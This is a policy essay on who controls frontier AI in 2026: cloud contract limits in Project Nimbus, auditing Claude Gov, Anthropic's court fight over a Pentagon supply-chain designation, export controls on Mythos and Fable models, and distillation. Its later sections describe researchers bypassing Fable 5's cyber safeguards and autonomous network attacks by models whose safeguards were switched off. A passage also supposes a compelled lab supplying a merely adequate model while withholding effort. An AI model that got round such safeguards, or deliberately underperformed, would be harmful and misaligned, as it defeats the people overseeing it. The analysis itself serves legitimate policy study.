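Google and Amazon may not have been free to do what Microsoft did. In 2021, a lawyer at Israel's finance ministry said publicly that the terms of that year's Project Nimbus contract prevented the companies from shutting down services or denying them to particular government bodies.

In October 2025 The Guardian and its two partners reported that Google and Amazon may not suspend or restrict Israel's access, even if a government user breaks their standard terms of service. The report, based partly on leaked finance ministry documents, said Israel may use any service that Israeli law permits, provided it doesn't infringe copyright or resell the companies' technology. A company that cut off a user anyway would risk financial penalties and a lawsuit. Israeli officials reportedly wanted these terms because they expected employees, shareholders or foreign courts to pressure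 the companies. Microsoft had also bid for Nimbus, and sources said it lost partly because it refused some of Israel's demands.

Google disputes part of this. It has long said that the Israeli ministries using its cloud agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that the contract is not aimed at classified or military work related to weapons or intelligence. Both accounts could be accurate if the policy formally applies but Google has given up the right to cut off service when a user breaks it, which would leave Google without an effective response.

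Google also seems to have known before signing that it would have very limited visibility into how Israel used the technology. The Intercept reported in May 2025 that Google had received internal warnings about this. An outside consultancy had also recommended withholding machine learning tools from Israel's security agencies.

If Unit 8200 did move its archive to Amazon, it left a company that was able to enforce its terms for one that had reportedly promised not to. The Israeli military could do this because it had a second supplier. People who worry about dependence on one company recommend having more than one supplier, but this also makes it harder for any single company to stop an abuse.

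### Which limits work

Training is the most dependable way to prevent a use that the model can recognise. It might stop a model from helping with a biological weapon on any network, because the request reveals the danger. But training can't reliably enforce a rule that depends on whose data a file contains or what happens after the model has answered. Anthropic's two limits mostly depend on facts like these, so better training would help only a little.

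Filters can catch patterns that would be missed by judging each request alone, such as thousands of similar requests from one account. They help a lab only if it can read the results and act on them. A government that wants the benefit of filters without letting the lab interrupt its use of the model could let the lab see the alerts but not block any answers. No such arrangement exists for Claude Gov.

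Microsoft was able to enforce a contract limit against Unit 8200 only because people with inside knowledge talked to journalists, its own records supported them, and it had kept the right to disable the service. With Claude Gov, Anthropic has no useful records and no way to shut it off. Anthropic could complain, sue or refuse to supply the next model, but only if someone told it about the breach, and a person who reveals classified information may go to prison.

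An unenforceable promise may still affect what people do. Officers and military lawyers often follow a contract without anyone checking, and an official who objects to an order can cite a written limit. Anthropic couldn't enforce its two limits, but the Pentagon still spent months trying to remove them. It would have had little reason to do so if it had expected to ignore them whenever they became inconvenient. Michael evidently thought the limits would constrain his department.

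### What an audit could add

An inspector with the right clearance could start with the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitoring tool already records. Congress or the Pentagon's inspector general could check a sample of the highest-scoring prompts and say publicly whether any broke the contract, without describing any operation.

Risk scores alone wouldn't be enough, because a surveillance request may look like ordinary data analysis. An auditor checking the limit on surveillance would need to know where each large dataset came from and how many of the people in it were Americans. An auditor checking the limit on autonomous warfare would need the system to record who approved each strike, how long they took, and how often they rejected the model's recommendation. If officers approved nearly every target within a few seconds, humans would have little real control. A log of refusals would help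 the Pentagon as much as Anthropic, because both could see whether Claude's built-in restrictions interfere with military work.

The military would keep these records, so an auditor would also need assurance that nobody had edited them. The system could compute a digital fingerprint of each day's log and send it to an outside body. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the log's contents, but it would no longer match if anyone changed the log. This wouldn't catch activity that the system never recorded.

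Cloud companies could do something similar without reading their customers' files. Microsoft could set a threshold for storage or AI use by a security customer and ask for an explanation when the customer crosses it. If the explanation was unconvincing, an independent reviewer could examine a sample of the data. Customers would have to agree to this in advance, and Israel's reported terms for Nimbus suggest that some would choose a supplier that doesn't require it.

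A detailed log of every target and every analyst's question would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service, so the military has a legitimate reason to limit who holds it. Auditing one company's model is also not enough, because the Pentagon could follow Anthropic's terms perfectly and use another company's model for the work those terms forbid. An inspector who wanted to know whether the military was conducting mass surveillance would have to examine all its suppliers' systems together.

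## Can a government force or punish a company that refuses?

When Anthropic refused to give up its two limits, the Trump administration threatened to force it to supply Claude without them, then tried to shut it out of all government work. Two courts have ruled on the ban, and they disagree. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but a federal judge has blocked the wider ban. No court has had to decide whether the government could have forced Anthropic to cooperate.

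### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to deploy AI across the department. A month later Anthropic reached an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

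The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept the any-lawful-use term. From December, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael spent three months exchanging emails and draft contract language. Judge Rita Lin, who later decided Anthropic's case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, found that these private talks stayed respectful. The two sides were less polite in public, and by February newspapers were quoting Hegseth that the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

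Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or insecure. But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

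These threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the other that the government needs it. If Hegseth really feared that Anthropic would sabotage Claude, forcing the company to keep supplying it would have been a strange solution, although a government can need a product and still distrust its maker.

### The ban and the paperwork

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on his social network that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help.

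Hegseth then posted on X, directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declaring that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon and Google, which both work for the Pentagon, to stop renting Anthropic the computers it runs on.

Agencies began to comply the same day. The government's personnel office blocked Claude, and State Department staff received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury had removed Claude by the end of the following week.

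The Pentagon documented its reasons after announcing its decision. Michael's four-page memorandum, which contains the Pentagon's entire risk analysis, is dated Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's post. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." A day or two later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days and applied the ban to contractors' work for the department.

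### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws that use the phrase "supply chain risk" but define it differently. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it was concerned that a global technology industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes it as rarely used and notes that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary purchasing rules.

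| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 (from 2010) | 41 U.S.C. 4713 (from 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defence secretary | The head of an agency |
| Risk | An "adversary" may sabotage, maliciously add functions to or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage, maliciously add functions to, extract data from or "otherwise manipulate" information technology |
| Effect | Excludes a supplier from sensitive national security systems | Can exclude a supplier from the agency's contracts and from subcontracts for its work |
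| Safeguards | Officials must consult, find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain this to Congress | Officials must make a similar finding and let the supplier respond, though they can postpone this in an emergency |
| Court | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Anthropic had to sue twice because Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, hear challenges under the 2018 law. It filed both cases on 9 March. In California, it challenged the designation under the 2010 law, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's post.

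The courts disagreed from the start. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, barring the government from enforcing the actions before her until she decided the case. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), the court accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" and agreed to hear the case quickly. But the judges thought a financial risk to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of the Pentagon's AI purchases during a war, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse explains.

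### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin heard final arguments on 30 July. In his live account of the hearing, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Parloff (2026) called the designation unprecedented. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on every claim but one, though she dismissed from the case some agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out the ban.

She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. She had direct evidence in Michael's memorandum, where he wrote that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because it was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". A company's interviews show very little about whether it will tamper with its software, so this complaint is hard to explain as a security concern.

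The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this for two reasons. The Pentagon had accepted the two limits for two years, during which it gave Anthropic a security clearance and never recorded a concern about supply chain risk. Its lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract allowed. If that were true, signing the Pentagon's contract would not have removed the danger, so the refusal to sign can't by itself explain the designation.

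Courts often give the government more freedom to respond to speech when it is acting as an employer or customer. Lin thought the administration had gone well beyond that role. A dissatisfied customer can buy elsewhere, but it can't normally forbid other businesses from trading with the seller. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for that part of his post. Lin added that Anthropic would have won even under the rule that gives the government more freedom.

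She also held that the Pentagon should have let Anthropic answer the accusations before acting on them. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had decided that the government owed this opportunity to Hesai, which it had labelled a Chinese military company. A hearing would have been useful in Anthropic's case because the main risk described in the memorandum was that the company could disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic could have explained that it had no way to do this, which the government later stopped disputing.

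Lin concluded that Congress passed the 2010 law because it was worried about adversaries who secretly corrupt a system, and that a company openly insisting on contract terms is nothing like that. The Pentagon had also skipped important steps. Its own rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth's identical letters to six congressional committees didn't discuss what gentler measures he had considered.

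Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, objected that Lin gave "too little weight to the operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Lin reasonably answered that the Pentagon could end the uncertainty by using its normal powers to replace Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help. The government's lawyers said those powers wouldn't apply to contractors that build Claude into their own products. This is the best practical argument for a designation, but Michael did not mention it in his memorandum. Lin also pointed to existing rules on subcontractors that seemed to cover the problem.

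Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products, mainly because it had barely argued the point. Judge Lin blocked the order anyway because it punished the company for speech. A president who gave the same order for a different reason might therefore succeed.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, and that judges owe it "more deference" when it assesses national security.

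The case depended largely on the meaning of the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. The majority disagreed, and took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", according to CCIA, the trade association that supported Anthropic. The majority wrote that the law is about "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On this reading, a company manipulates a model's design when it trains the model to refuse a task, even if its motives are good.

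The majority also rejected the constitutional claims that had succeeded in California. In the court's opinion, Katsas wrote that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company had refused an essential contract term, not because it supported regulating AI. He also thought Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Anthropic (2026) had told the court that it did not receive the formal determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority as saying that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the competing risks.

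Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had already criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, Bloomberg Government reported. She concluded from the law's wording and history that Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had stated its limits openly, so in her view it did not fit the definition. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a limit that the Pentagon considers unreasonable is a definite threat.

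The statute's wording gives the majority some support. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "adversary" in 2010, and put "maliciously" before only one of the listed acts. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, which suggests that Congress meant something similar to sabotage. Frazier argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's statements pointed to different threats.

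Henderson's warning matters for every AI lab. If a supplier's motives don't matter, OpenAI also seems to "manipulate" its product, because it controls the safety software on its Pentagon service. The defence secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work, but judges who defer to him on national security are unlikely to question those findings closely. Whether a lab is designated may then depend largely on the secretary's opinion of it.

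### What remains in force

The two courts could both be right about the statutes, since they interpreted different laws. Their findings about why the Pentagon acted are harder to reconcile. They may differ because the D.C. Circuit judged only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, while Lin also judged the orders announced on social media. A customer's objection to a contract term would explain removing Claude from its own systems, but punishment is a much better explanation for stopping the housing finance regulator from using it.

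The September ruling allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling bars civilian agencies from carrying out Trump's ban, and a defence contractor may still use Claude for its other customers. Lin also ruled that the designation under the 2010 law should be set aside, but this makes little difference to the Pentagon while the other designation stands. Neither court ordered anyone to buy Claude.

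On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that other American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

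The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak support for a forecast, but courts grant such requests so rarely that even this record is notable.

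The California case could also change. On 2 April, the government appealed against Lin's March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has appealed against her August decision. If the appeals courts disagree about the government's motives, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to step in.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

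Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The company made these estimates to show a judge how badly it needed help, but the government offered no evidence against them.

Some customers reacted within weeks. More than a hundred businesses told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth several million dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. Trade associations told Lin that their members had ended contracts and frozen partnerships because they could not tell what the rules now required.

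The injunction stopped most of this. By the summer the government argued that Anthropic had suffered no real harm, since its revenue and valuation had risen and it had not yet lost its federal contracts. Judge Lin replied that the company was doing well because she had blocked the ban. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its own contracts in March, so the government's lawyers may have been describing the situation after Lin restored those contracts.

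Both could be right. Anthropic kept growing while the designation under the 2018 law stayed in force. This suggests that it can afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer, and that the main danger was the attempt to scare off its other customers. Some of that danger remains. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that does both military and civilian work may find it simpler to drop Claude than to keep the two kinds of work separate.

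Anthropic's technology was good enough that parts of the government still sought it despite the ban. In April Amodei discussed the Mythos model with senior White House officials, and news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. A company with a more ordinary product would have had much less protection, and might have gone bankrupt before any judge ruled.

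### Whether the government could compel an AI lab

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that factories would fill military orders before civilian ones. Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order under the Act risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The government can also use the Act to demand information. President Biden's 2023 executive order used it to make the developers of the most powerful AI models report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

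The Act would be easiest to use if the Pentagon wanted more of what a lab already sells. The president could order Anthropic to keep supplying Claude Gov, or to serve the military first when computing capacity was short. Congress had similar orders in mind when it wrote about steel and aircraft parts.

It is much less clear that the president could use the Act to remove a usage policy. Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a supplier may reject an order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could argue that its two limits were such terms, because the Pentagon had accepted them for two years. The government would reply that a supplier can't use its terms to defeat an order the president considers necessary for defence. No court has decided the question. If the government won, Anthropic's limits would stop applying on classified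 networks immediately, because they are only a promise there and nobody would need to change the model.

Forcing a lab to train a different model would be even harder. The same rules let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and a Claude retrained to carry out autonomous attacks would arguably be a new product. Anthropic would probably also claim that the First Amendment protects its choices about how Claude responds. Congress excluded employment contracts from the Act's priority power, so the president could not order researchers to stay and build a model, even after ordering their company to deliver one.

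Without the Act, a president would have little to rely on. In 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

Even a lawful order might not get the Pentagon what it wants. A reluctant manufacturer can still make good shells, and an inspector can measure them, but a reluctant AI lab could meet its obligations with an adequate model while its best researchers left or worked on something else. The Pentagon would find it hard to prove that the lab could have done better. Hegseth wants each new model within a month of its release, so he needs a lab's continuing effort, which the law is poorly suited to compel. He also had willing suppliers in xAI and OpenAI.

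Congress could settle much of this. It could add hostile intent to the 2018 definition, or specify whether a president can override a supplier's limits under the Defense Production Act. Most of that act expires unless Congress renews it. But Axios reported in April that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI. Until Congress acts, a lab that receives a similar ultimatum will know that the Pentagon can stop buying from it, but not whether it can keep its other customers or refuse a compulsory order.

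## Who decides which countries get the strongest AI models?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about what American forces could do with Claude. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter barring every foreign national from using the company's two newest models, then lifted the ban 18 days later. The labs now choose their own customers again, but they consult the US government about their most capable models and know how quickly it can overrule them. A foreign government that wants such a model has to persuade the company that makes it, and sometimes the US government too.

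### What a state gains from a frontier model

Cyber operations provide the best measurements of what a frontier model can add to a state's power. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks and measures how far a model can break into them without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these tests, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

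AISI later spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted weaknesses. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

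AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the public would not get the same results. Nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. A company with a good security team might have noticed the intruder and disconnected the affected machines. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

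Cheap attacks matter to a state because skilled hackers are scarce. A thousand break-ins would cost roughly $168,000 in model use if real networks were as easy to break into as Zero Energy, though many would be harder. An intelligence agency would still need people to choose targets, hide its involvement and interpret what it stole, but it could attempt far more operations than its staff could run by hand. The same model can also search a country's own systems for flaws before an enemy finds them, so a state without access is worse off in both attack and defence.

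AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models have reached the company's "Critical" level. OpenAI puts a model at this level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic made the first of these access decisions itself. In early April 2026 it withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to roughly 50 organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to find and fix flaws in important software. By early June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. People still had to check and repair them, which had become slower than finding them.

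On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners, in more than 15 countries. It chose them largely by how much harm an attack on their software could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. This choice also helps people in countries with no partner, because a fix to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it.

A government needs its own access to the strongest AI models to check software that nobody else uses. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a post by Britain's science department (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes weekly sessions in which specialists used frontier AI to search the British government's public code for unknown flaws.

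Anthropic worked with the US government for several weeks before expanding Glasswing, but Anthropic still seems to have chosen the partners itself.

### The order of 12 June

On the day Anthropic announced the expansion, President Trump signed an executive order on the most capable models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains that the order invited labs to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days, and then to release it to "trusted partners" before anyone else. Participation was voluntary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying the order did not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing". According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), the order gave the government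 no veto over launches.

Ten days later the government used export controls to much the same effect as a veto. On 9 June Anthropic had released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, for the public, had filters that blocked many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. According to Quartz, the US government and AISI had both helped test them before launch, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

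On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes the ban as the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

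Anthropic said that day that the letter gave no details of the security concern (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the ban to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

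If Anthropic's tests were sound, the finding that prompted the ban gave foreign users only what they could get elsewhere. The government may still have reasonably worried that a trick that gets past a filter in a harmless case might lead to one that works in a dangerous case. Fable 5's filters were all that separated its users from Mythos 5's abilities. But officials did not make this argument publicly at the time.

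### How the ban ended

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that these included major companies and government agencies. *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026) notes that the administration did not publicly explain how it chose them. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable to everyone for a few more days.

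OpenAI announced the same day that it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It gave the model to a small group of vetted partners and shared their details with the authorities, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The government had not ordered the delay, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

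The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, it dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for government research. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but refuses more harmless requests than before.

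According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. This might worry customers in places such as Paris or Seoul.

### Who may use the strongest models in December 2026

The government finished the voluntary framework for reviewing new models by its August deadline but did not publish it. The framework's tests and thresholds are classified, according to The Next Web, though OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. Fortune (2026) reported that the list of trusted partners was also not public, and that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers.

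Even law firms give different accounts of who chooses the trusted partners. Skadden says labs and the government choose them together, while WilmerHale calls them "government-selected". The difference matters to foreign governments, because a company can argue on their behalf if labs help choose, but otherwise they have to convince Washington directly.

Access to the models depends on which version a customer wants. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. OpenAI also reserves unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models for vetted users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

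| Model | Who may use it | Who chooses the users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | The public, with strong cyber and biology safeguards | Anthropic, which excludes China and some other places |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | The public, with cyber safeguards | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's cyber models without the usual restrictions | Vetted researchers, governments and companies | OpenAI |
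| Open-weight models | Anyone with enough hardware | Nobody, after publication |

The two labs make these choices on their own authority, since the Commerce Department has lifted its controls and the executive order doesn't require a licence. But the department can impose the controls again, and the labs' cooperation is voluntary in much the same sense as Planet's decision to withhold its images of Iran. Because the framework is secret, a foreign customer whose access is late or limited may not know whether to blame the company or Washington, as Ukraine found when its drones slowed down.

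Access also varies within the US government. Since 30 November, verified security teams in the American public sector have been able to use Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's government cloud, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). But the Pentagon may still exclude Claude from its own systems. Nextgov reported in June that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 because of the supply chain dispute (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026). Within one month, the government treated the model as too dangerous for foreigners while some of its own intelligence staff were losing access for an unrelated reason.

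A lab can also sell a model's results without giving the buyer access to the model. In August Anthropic began using Mythos 5 to scan business customers' code through a separate product, Claude Security. The customer receives a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't instruct Mythos directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk than direct access. Selling only the results could let a lab help a foreign government defend itself without giving it a tool for attack. The separation isn't perfect, because a government that learns of a flaw in software other people use could exploit it against anyone who hasn't yet repaired it.

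### Allies that asked for access

Britain has come closest to regular access. AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their June launch, and GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI released it. In return, the labs get expert testing that few other governments can offer. Early access helps Britain measure the threat and warn its companies. After the Zero Energy results, for example, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. However, permission to test a model doesn't allow British intelligence to use it in operations.

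The European Union's cybersecurity agency spent weeks negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos, which it considered essential to its work, according to Wondrasek in *Anthropic’s Two-Tier AI Strategy and the Governance Questions That Follow*. The agency is responsible for the security of 27 countries, yet it had to bargain with a foreign company for a tool that American firms already had. The EU did have an alternative, since OpenAI lists EU institutions among the recipients of its special access for cyberdefence.

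The June ban treated allies and adversaries alike. AlternativeTo's *Anthropic disables all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 model access* reports that it covered foreign governments, companies and individuals. Anthropic says the ban ended through talks with American agencies and Amazon. On 30 June, some American organisations already had Mythos 5 back, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about its international Glasswing partners. In August, it was still expanding Glasswing with US officials.

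An ally that can't get one model can try another American lab, download an open-weight model or pay for a national alternative. The last two reduce its dependence on the United States, so if Washington refuses allies often, it will lose some of the influence that makes its refusals matter. China had less reason to ask for access because American labs had already excluded it. Its companies built their own models and, according to the United States, copied American ones.

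### How long a refusal works

Withholding a model keeps its abilities from a rival only until the rival builds, copies or downloads an equivalent. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April, and within about two months GPT-5.5, from the American lab OpenAI, had reached a similar level in AISI's cyberattack tests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

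The lag for other developers is less certain. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards. Six months have now passed. Anthropic did not say which companies it meant. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the American leaders, so 6 to 12 months is a reasonable working assumption for them too. Kimi K2.7 succeeded with the Amazon finding, but so did much weaker models, so its success does not show that it had caught up. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI.

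The size of this lead depends on how fast models improve. AISI measures a model's cyber ability by the length of the tasks it can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

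Suppose the length of task that the leader's model can complete doubles every d months, and a rival reaches each level of ability L months after the leader. At any moment, the leader's model can then complete tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as the rival's model can.

| Rival's lag | Leader's advantage if ability doubles every 8 months | Leader's advantage if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
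| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |

These figures are based on a constant lag and steady progress. Newer models have improved faster than AISI projected, so the leader's advantage may be larger than the table shows. Chip restrictions could lengthen the lag, and successful copying could shorten it.

A nearly sixfold advantage could matter a great deal between two well-equipped states if each uses its model to look for flaws that the other's has missed. It does much less to protect a neglected hospital network. Unless somebody repairs that network, a rival can break into it once the rival's models match the ability that Mythos Preview had in April 2026, however much American models have improved since.

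Anthropic describes Glasswing as a way to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get similar models. By that reasoning, refusing allies access does harm, because their defenders lose some of the time that the refusal is meant to provide. The case for refusal is stronger if a model would probably leak from an ally to an adversary, or if the ally might use it for attacks that the United States opposes.

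### Copying by distillation

A rival can shorten the lag by *distillation*, which means sending a stronger model a large number of prompts and training another model to give similar answers. The rival needs enough access to send the prompts, but it doesn't need the stronger model's parameters.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, so a company that distills their models for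 that purpose can break its contract.

Observers disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese labs. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Stopping it would lengthen the lag considerably if the official is right, but if the other two are, Chinese labs would lose a shortcut and keep advancing through their own research.

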